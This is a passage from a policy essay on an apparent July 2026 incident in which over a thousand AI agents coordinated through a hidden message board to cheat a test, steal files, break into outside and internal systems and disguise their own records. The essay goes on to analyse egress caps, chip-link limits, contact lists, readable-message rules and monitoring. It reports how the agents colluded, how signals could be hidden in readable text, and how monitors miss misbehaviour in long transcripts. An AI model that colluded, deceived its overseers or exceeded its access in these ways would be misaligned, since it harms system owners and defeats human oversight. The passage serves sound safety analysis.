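| Messages | 9.5 MB | 22 B/s |
| File fragments | 195 MB | 450 B/s |
| Everything written | 204 MB | under 0.5 KB/s |
| Everything written, if all 1,200 agents read it once | 245 GB | 570 KB/s |

The messages alone averaged about four or five times the data rate of one person speaking. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 MB/s to block training. At that rate, everything the agents wrote in five days would take less than four minutes to send. Even if every agent had read all of it, the average data rate would have stayed below the cap. The investigators could not classify about 75,000 other entries, but including them would raise the totals by less than a tenth.

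The real traffic may have been higher, because agents read the same material repeatedly. By the evening of 9 July, a list of the board's top-level entries was 14 MB long. If 1,200 agents had each fetched a list of that size once an hour, they would have used 4.7 MB/s in total, and a cap on their combined traffic would have slowed the board. But the agents were already learning to avoid the long list. Some set up separate mailboxes so that an agent could read only the messages meant for it, and a cap would have given them more reason to do so.

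The estimate also leaves out what the agents took from other companies. The largest single download that OpenAI describes, a 731 MB private file, would have taken about 12 minutes at 1 MB/s. A cap low enough to stop large-scale training would therefore not have stopped the joint planning or this theft.

The files on the board also could not have contained a large model, because by this estimate they came to about 200 MB in total, and even a 26-billion-parameter model takes up 52 GB. The agents used the board to exchange advice, programs, passwords and results. This kind of exchange needs the least bandwidth, and in this case it was enough for a serious attack.

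The number of requests was a better warning sign than the amount of data in the messages. The part of the store that held the main board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Only 1.2 million belonged to the board, and most of the rest seemed to come from other attempts to cheat. A similar surge had already put the store out of action on 4 July. An alarm for agents that contact a software store thousands of times more often than their work requires might have caught this activity, which a limit on bytes would have missed.

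### How far to trust the investigators' account

The basic counts are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for the senders of 100 randomly chosen messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and the probable sender of six more. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication through the store. Agents also used several smaller channels, including some on the public internet.

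The agents' goals and how well they coordinated are less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word pieces, far too much for the three investigators to read in six days, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had also run some of the agents in the attack, though only about 5 per cent of them. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated those agents were. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

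Some of the records may also be false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent disguised one or more of its actions. All the cases the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot, but a more skilful disguise would have been harder to find.

OpenAI limited the investigators to events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the last week of that period. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the seven questions. Six closely match ones the investigators had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The investigators did not examine the boards that agents had used in May or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, so those parts of the story rely on OpenAI's account. OpenAI also removed some figures and technical details to protect trade secrets, and it allowed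 only 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The lack of a comparison matters most when judging whether isolation would have made the agents safer. The transcripts come from agents that used the board or took part in the break-in, so they do not show how many of the tens of thousands of other agents cheated or tried to break out without contact. Even with that data, comparing the two groups would be unfair, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to find the board. A proper test would run the same model on the same tasks, with and without a way to communicate, in a network that the agents could not escape. Outsiders cannot do this with the original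 model, which OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted.

### How near this came to a takeover

Cotra wrote in an essay published the same week as the report that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. In a typical earlier case, one agent edited a test or looked at an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents joined projects that continued after individual runs ended, and looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

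She argues that another equally large jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. In late August she expected leading agents would probably be able to do this within six months. Such a group could bring newer models into the operation and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could come to control the development of later models. Governments and armed forces might depend on those models by that time, and the group could then gain real power.

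Nobody has defined the scale behind the 50 per cent, so it is neither a probability nor a measurement. One reader asked how a takeover would happen and doubted that most of the obvious mechanisms, such as a robot coup or advanced nanotechnology, would be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months applied to the hidden operation and that any takeover would come later. A third suggested a simpler description of the incident, in which systems that try very hard to complete a task find that messages and concealment help.

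That simpler description fits the July evidence well. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators report no plan that went beyond it. The agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer and only rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish. The leading coordinators stopped with them, and the attack faded. A group with an aim that outlasted the test would have had reason to prepare for such an interruption.

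What the agents were able to do is more worrying. By 19 July, they had administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity that day, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face, but did not link the two until 20 July. Cotra argues that the agents could easily have been more secretive if their target had been human investigators. Nothing in either report suggests that a safeguard kept them from being more secretive.

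OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In its preliminary tests, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. That result is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but less so about Cotra's scenario, which starts inside the company, where researchers had been running the models without those protections.

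Jack Clark sees the attack as a warning because the agents cooperated. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) worries that AI systems are both better at coordinating than people and much faster. The agents were clearly fast, since they began as strangers and built a working organisation in about a day. It is doubtful that they coordinated better than people. They overwrote one another's work, acted on mistaken theories about why their computers restarted, and spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, which a single correct guess would have revealed. But people would also struggle to organise a thousand strangers through such short messages, and other agents will try to do the same.

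### What OpenAI changed

During its first response, on 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. It blocked the hacking test from running and later removed the store from this research environment. It also stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it.

The new design relies on several barriers that should not fail together. Risky code must run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates it from the real one. Two independent sets of network controls limit what that machine can reach. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents share, because a shared service defeated the old design. High-risk agents are no longer allowed to reach the internet directly or through another system, although some can still use stored copies of web pages when their work requires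 it.

These measures should make a break-out harder, but keeping agents from communicating inside the network is a stricter requirement. Agents can pass messages through any shared service where one agent can change something that another can see. OpenAI plans to have its own models search continually for such weaknesses. It is also adding alarms for unusual volumes of data, which could catch the theft of a large file but would probably miss messages sent at half a kilobyte a second.

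OpenAI says communication between agents is not inherently a problem, and it still trains models to work together through its official tool. But it is also adding training meant to make agents resist messages from unverified channels. If this works, a hidden board would be less dangerous even when agents find one, because fewer of them would act on what they read there. The training could also make agents less likely to act on useful warnings from other agents. OpenAI has published no results yet.

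Other changes concern how staff respond. In June, on-call staff found the board and let the test continue. OpenAI is now setting rules on when staff must escalate warning signs, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Automatic monitors read the agents' reasoning during training and testing, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting something serious. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

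*Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* raises the worry that OpenAI's basic approach is "fatally flawed". It also calls the attack on Hugging Face fortunate, because outsiders would not otherwise have learned of the failures inside OpenAI. The second point is hard to dispute, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

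OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this claim already knowing the details of the incident. The July agents also described their plans openly in their reasoning, and the monitors would be much less useful against agents that did not.

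## Limits in use and limits proposed

OpenAI designed its new barriers after an attack. Anthropic had already begun to limit the data leaving its servers, mainly to protect its model weights. Researchers have proposed other limits that operators, chip makers or governments would enforce.

| Limit | What it restricts | Who would enforce it | Main route affected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Data rate out of secured servers | The developer | Copying | In use |
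| Fixed Set | Fast links between groups of chips | The chips themselves | Shared learning | Proposed |
| Contact list | Which agents and websites an agent can reach | The operator or a shared platform | Coordination | In partial use |
| Readable language | The form of messages | The operator | Coordination | Proposed |
| Knowledge metering | What an AI system learns from people or other systems | The developer | Shared learning | Proposed |

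### Caps on data leaving the servers

Anthropic introduced its egress limit in 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These protect models that could give real help to someone planning serious harm, because a thief could run a stolen copy without Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic called the limit preliminary and more experimental than its other main security measures. It did not give a data rate, but it aimed to eventually set the cap so low that even a thief who had broken through most other defences would find it very hard to get the weights out unnoticed. The work also required engineers to find out what data was leaving the company's internal systems, which was useful immediately.

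According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the same limit would make it harder for Claude Opus 4.6 to escape by sending out its own weights, and staff who watch for unusual outgoing traffic might catch the attempt. The report does not treat any single safeguard as strong on its own.

The ASL-3 safeguards are not designed to stop states that target Anthropic specifically, or insiders with lasting access to systems that handle the weights. An AI agent with broad access to a company's computers resembles such an insider. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that the model occasionally received fairly sensitive internal access.

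Anthropic also enforces the cap on itself. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the company falls short of its own standard. The dispute is partly about which attackers the standard covers. Anthropic uses outside auditors, but it has not published the rate, so other people can't calculate how long a theft would take.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests that a developer might be able to cap the total data its inference servers send out, so that even an attacker with complete control of them could not extract the weights. The cap must still let customers' answers through, so whether this works depends on how large the model is compared with the text it produces. A node of 72 chips puts out at most about 1.44 MB of text a second, so 100 such nodes need a cap of at least 144 MB/s. A thief who used all of that traffic could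 remove a 10 TB model in 19 hours, though customers would notice that their answers had stopped. A thief who used only 1 per cent of it would need 80 days, or 20 days after compressing the weights to a quarter of their size.

The protection weakens as the service grows. With 1,000 nodes, 1 per cent of the traffic could carry the uncompressed model out in eight days. If customers of the 100-node service used only half the allowance, a thief could use the other half to send the weights out in about 39 hours without delaying anyone. The developer would therefore need both a cap and an alarm that compares outgoing data with the text customers have requested.

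Experts disagree about whether such caps are worthwhile. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 specialists for its study *Securing AI Model Weights*. Some thought that limiting the output of systems with access to weights was extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate use. Others thought it was ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may disagree partly because, as the calculation shows, the same cap is strong for a large model with few users and weak for a small model with many.

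RAND's highest security level goes further and puts weights not used to serve customers on a completely isolated network. Even people with approved access could not take large amounts of data out of the room. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level, partly because customers need models to be available online. Anthropic sees its egress limit as a step towards an isolated network, which it may eventually need.

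Egress limits do little to protect the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which a person could pass on in a brief conversation. RAND notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a developer can't secure it on one server as it can with weights. An AI that discovered a better training method could describe it in a few pages. That leak could matter as much to an intelligence explosion as a stolen model, if the recipient had enough chips to use the method.

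### Limits on links between chips

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a mechanism called Fixed Set in 2024. Each chip would exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. A buyer could use the group for ordinary work but could not join many groups into a cluster for training a leading model. Fixed Set would leave the links inside the group fast, unlike the 2022 export rule, which slowed every link a chip had.

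The group size is hard to choose. Eight chips with 80 GB of memory each could not hold DeepSeek-R1 even at one byte per parameter, so a limit of eight would block the ordinary use of large models. Sixteen could hold it, but in Rahman's simulation, a developer with 34 sites of 16 chips each completed a run of 10²⁵ useful operations over ordinary broadband. Fixed Set would therefore also need a very low cap on traffic between groups, close to the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested on their small cluster. The limit would be part of the chip, so it would not depend on software that the operator could falsify, but an owner would have years to look for a way around it.

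An interconnect limit could also help governments check that others are keeping an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher, who later supervised the interconnect test, and his co-authors work at MIRI. Covenant-72B, which used the most computing of the models trained over the internet, used about half the 10²⁴ limit, and DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit.

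The coalition would enforce these thresholds by locating AI chips, tracking new ones and monitoring how their owners use them. Inspectors would first determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. A cap on links between groups of chips would help by slowing large pretraining runs, but the coalition would still need inspectors because the cap would not measure how many operations the chips perform.

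Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and check compliance through means including interviews and whistleblowers. The ban would cover a gap left by a cap on chip links, because researchers can develop and share better algorithms without sending much data. But it would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, because researchers can work out ideas on paper.

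### Contact lists for agents

Some operators already restrict what their agents can access. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic describes autonomous coding agents that run in closed environments and can reach only approved websites and some internal tools. A contact list similarly limits which other agents an agent can communicate with. For example, an insurer might let the agent that reads claims send its findings only to the agent that estimates costs.

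The number of possible contacts grows much faster than the number of agents. Among 1,200 agents, roughly as many as joined OpenAI's hidden boards, there are 719,400 possible pairs. If each agent could contact only a supervising program, the operator would have 1,200 links to check. However, the experiments on teams showed that sending everything through a manager can slow the work badly. One bad manager could also influence every agent.

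Who can enforce a contact list depends on who owns the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

- **One organisation governs every agent.** It can set the list and change it without asking anyone.
- **Several organisations share a platform under agreed rules.** Each controls only its own agents, so the list needs common enforcement, and members may have reasons to break it.
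- **Agents meet on the open internet.** No central authority exists, and an organisation can restrict its own agents but not the strangers that contact them.

Reid and colleagues stress that controls become harder for an organisation to apply at each stage. A takeover that involved agents from many companies would fall into the last two situations, where contact lists are hardest to enforce. But inside an AI company, where agents might help to build their successors, one organisation owns everything and can act immediately.

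Even there, a list covers only the channels its writers know about. Anthropic runs automatic tests to catch gaps in its barriers, such as checking that two machines meant to be isolated from each other cannot exchange traffic. It admits that mistakes in setting up closed environments may sometimes let a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview escape. A test of direct links between two machines would not have found OpenAI's message board, because the agents communicated through a shared software store.

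### Messages that people can read

Another proposal would let agents communicate as much as they like, but only in language that people can follow. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at the University of Cambridge, has argued for such a rule. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has suggested unplugging agents that start using their own language.

Anthropic's safety case already relies on readable messages. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic considers what would happen if one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 picked up harmful aims from text it read and tried to pass them on to other copies. The copy could edit code, send internal messages or ask a user to post something, and in each case software or employees might read the text. Anthropic concludes that a person would probably notice a long plan that reached hundreds of copies over a few days. It adds that the first attempt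 might fail, or make the copies behave so strangely that someone investigated.

The later report on Claude Mythos Preview is more cautious. Anthropic concedes that people might not be able to interpret even text, and that models might find channels nobody monitors. It considers the remaining risk low, partly because recent models often struggle to write complex codes that a monitor can't break. That evidence could quickly become outdated if models get better at writing such codes.

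Readable messages can also hide short signals. If a message has ten places where either of two words would sound natural, the word choices can encode ten bits, enough to choose among plans that both agents already know. Hiding a new 10 KB plan this way would take 8,000 such messages, so a readability rule makes it much harder for agents to share a complicated plan in secret but does little to prevent a signal to start one they already know. The agents would still need a shared code for the signal, which copies of one model might work out separately.

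The rule probably reduces performance only slightly at present, because agents that exchange internal states do only modestly better than agents that use text. Deciding what counts as readable is harder. Agents that write software have to send each other code and data, and OpenAI's agents cut files into nearly a million fragments that nobody could have read one at a time. Schmidt's remedy raises the same difficulty, since somebody would have to decide when abbreviations and technical notation had become a new language. A readability rule would have changed little in July 2026, because the agents' messages were mostly in readable English.

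### Drexler's proposal to meter knowledge

K. Eric Drexler, then writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed controlling what an AI system learns rather than how fast it can communicate. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumes that AI can already improve itself, that nobody understands how it works inside, and that companies will use it anyway. His method has five steps:

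1. An advanced AI builds the smallest system it can that is still able to learn any subject. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how much information it takes to specify something.
2. Testers check that the small system learns well when someone teaches it. Because facts about the world take up space and are easy to teach later, the system should contain very few of them.
3. Developers teach separate copies one speciality each, such as proving theorems or designing circuits, and keep a record of everything they teach. Drexler calls this control of inputs "knowledge metering".
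4. They can shrink each specialist again to remove knowledge it doesn't need, or even its ability to learn.
5. They restart the specialist from a saved version for each task, so it remembers nothing from earlier ones.

Drexler modeled the small system on newborn children. A baby can learn any language but knows no words, and no amount of intelligence would let it guess the vocabulary of Chinese. Similarly, a brilliant system that had never been given information about people, companies or computer networks would have trouble planning to take control of them.

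The specialists would work together through narrow channels. In Drexler's example of an engineering system, one program discusses a design with the user in words and sketches. Another turns the request into a purely physical specification. Further specialists propose designs, test them in simulation and store good ones in a catalogue. The catalogue lets the system accumulate knowledge, but only about engineering. A data cap could not enforce that restriction, because it would treat a gigabyte of aircraft designs the same as a gigabyte of stolen passwords.

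Drexler himself identified the main weakness, which is that a group of safe specialists can be dangerous together because they may collectively have the broad knowledge that each one lacks. It can also be very hard to judge what a highly intelligent system could infer from the material it receives. And the method has to start before any AI is dangerous enough to sabotage it, since an AI carries out the first step.

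Progress since 2015 has made the proposal harder to apply. Language models gain their general ability by training on an enormous range of human writing, so they also acquire the knowledge Drexler wanted to leave out. He presented no experiment, and nobody has shown that a nearly empty system could match a leading model after studying only one subject. Restarting agents and giving them fixed forms for messages are easier to adopt now. But restarts failed to erase what OpenAI's agents had learned, because the agents had saved it in a shared store, and fixed forms can leave out facts a team needs.

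### Lost work, hidden chips and rivals

Each of these limits might do more harm than good. A ban on messages between agents would most hinder tasks that need a long joint search, while an egress limit affects few people except those who move large files. A low cap on chip links would have the greatest drawbacks. Its purpose is to delay training, so its supporters have to argue that the delay is worthwhile.

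Developers could also evade a cap by training on secret chips. Scher and colleagues reply that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments could find through sales records, electricity use, inspections and informers. This reply is persuasive for a large data centre, but weaker for the secret developer in Rahman's simulation, who used 544 chips across 34 sites to complete a run ten times larger than the proposed ban allows. At roughly 0.7 kW per chip, each site would need about 11 kW for its chips, too little to stand out. Tracking new chips from the factory would help more, but would not find those that companies have already sold.

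A company or country that accepts limits alone may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They acknowledge that the agreement they propose would give up America's lead, impose costs on industry, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist.

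Rivalry between companies is less of an obstacle to egress limits and contact lists that a company applies internally. Anthropic had a commercial reason to protect its weights whatever its competitors did, and a company whose agents attack outsiders may have to pay for the damage. But these reasons support a limit only if it doesn't noticeably slow research, because a company that keeps a limit that does will lose time to any rival without one.

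### Fewer channels or watched channels

The DeepMind researchers prefer channels that people can inspect to a ban that agents might evade. Whether that is the better choice depends on how well the inspection works. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report, an AI monitor checked at least 10 per cent of Claude's code edits and commands for more than 90 per cent of employees. If a plan passed through 50 sessions and the monitor had an independent 10 per cent chance of checking each, it would have a 99.5 per cent chance of checking at least one of them.

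The monitor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Software filtered and summarised them, and a researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. One unusual message could easily be missed among so many, though a plan that spread widely would have more chances to be noticed.

Long records also make monitors less reliable. Anthropic tested two versions of a monitor on 20 difficult cases of misbehaviour, and they caught 90 and 87 per cent. When 200,000 tokens of harmless work came before the misbehaviour, the rates fell to 68 and 63 per cent. When another 200,000 harmless tokens came after it, they fell to 5 and 32 per cent. Anthropic considers the last test less realistic, because in practice the monitor runs many times during a session. The cases did not specifically test messages between agents, but an agent could hide a message in ordinary work.

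Coverage has improved since then but is still incomplete. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later report, points out that monitoring still left out some employees and some use of sensitive computers. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents.

Anthropic also admits that its monitoring works partly because the models don't know its details, and that an earlier model could in principle pass those details on. This is a realistic way for a monitored channel to become less safe over time, since the July agents left notes that later agents used. Staff can also fail to act on what they see, as happened at OpenAI in June.

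An operator can both limit the channels between agents and monitor them. With fewer channels, people have less to read and can more easily tell what is abnormal, and Anthropic says its egress limit makes monitoring more manageable for this reason. An operator could reasonably give agents one recorded channel that meets their needs, block the others as far as possible, and treat any message outside the approved channel as a reason to stop the agents. This would still require someone with the authority to stop them and a monitor that can detect a harmful plan inside the approved channel.

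### Fewer agents, or none

Governments or companies could instead limit how many agents do AI research. The effect in the growth equation depends on what they count. If they cut the hardware for AI researchers to a hundredth, research would become about 16 times slower with a λ of 0.6. But better software would still let the remaining chips do more work, so the cut would lower c without ending an acceleration.

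Holding the amount of research work constant would break this loop. With the β and starting growth rate from the earlier worked example, a constant workforce would take 4.3 years for the first tenfold gain and 13.7 years for the second, longer than under either communication limit in that example.

A cap of 1,000 agents would not keep the workforce's research capacity constant, because each new version could think faster or waste less effort. To keep it constant, the regulator would have to measure how much research each agent does, which is much harder than counting chips. A cap would also leave fewer agents available for a joint attack, but a smaller group with better access could still do serious harm.

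Stopping the agents interrupts shared learning, copying and coordination all at the same time, at least on computers the operator controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a temporary version of this, in which the company paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a new monitor. It modified the monitor to avoid training the models to evade it. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some tasks were still waiting for human review or a better monitor.

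A pause like this loses weeks of work, while a communication limit may slow the work a little every day. A pause also works without anyone having to guess which channel the agents will use. But it starts only after somebody has noticed a problem, and it can't stop a copy on someone else's computer. An egress limit helps with the second problem because if stealing the weights takes weeks instead of hours, staff have time to act before the weights get out.
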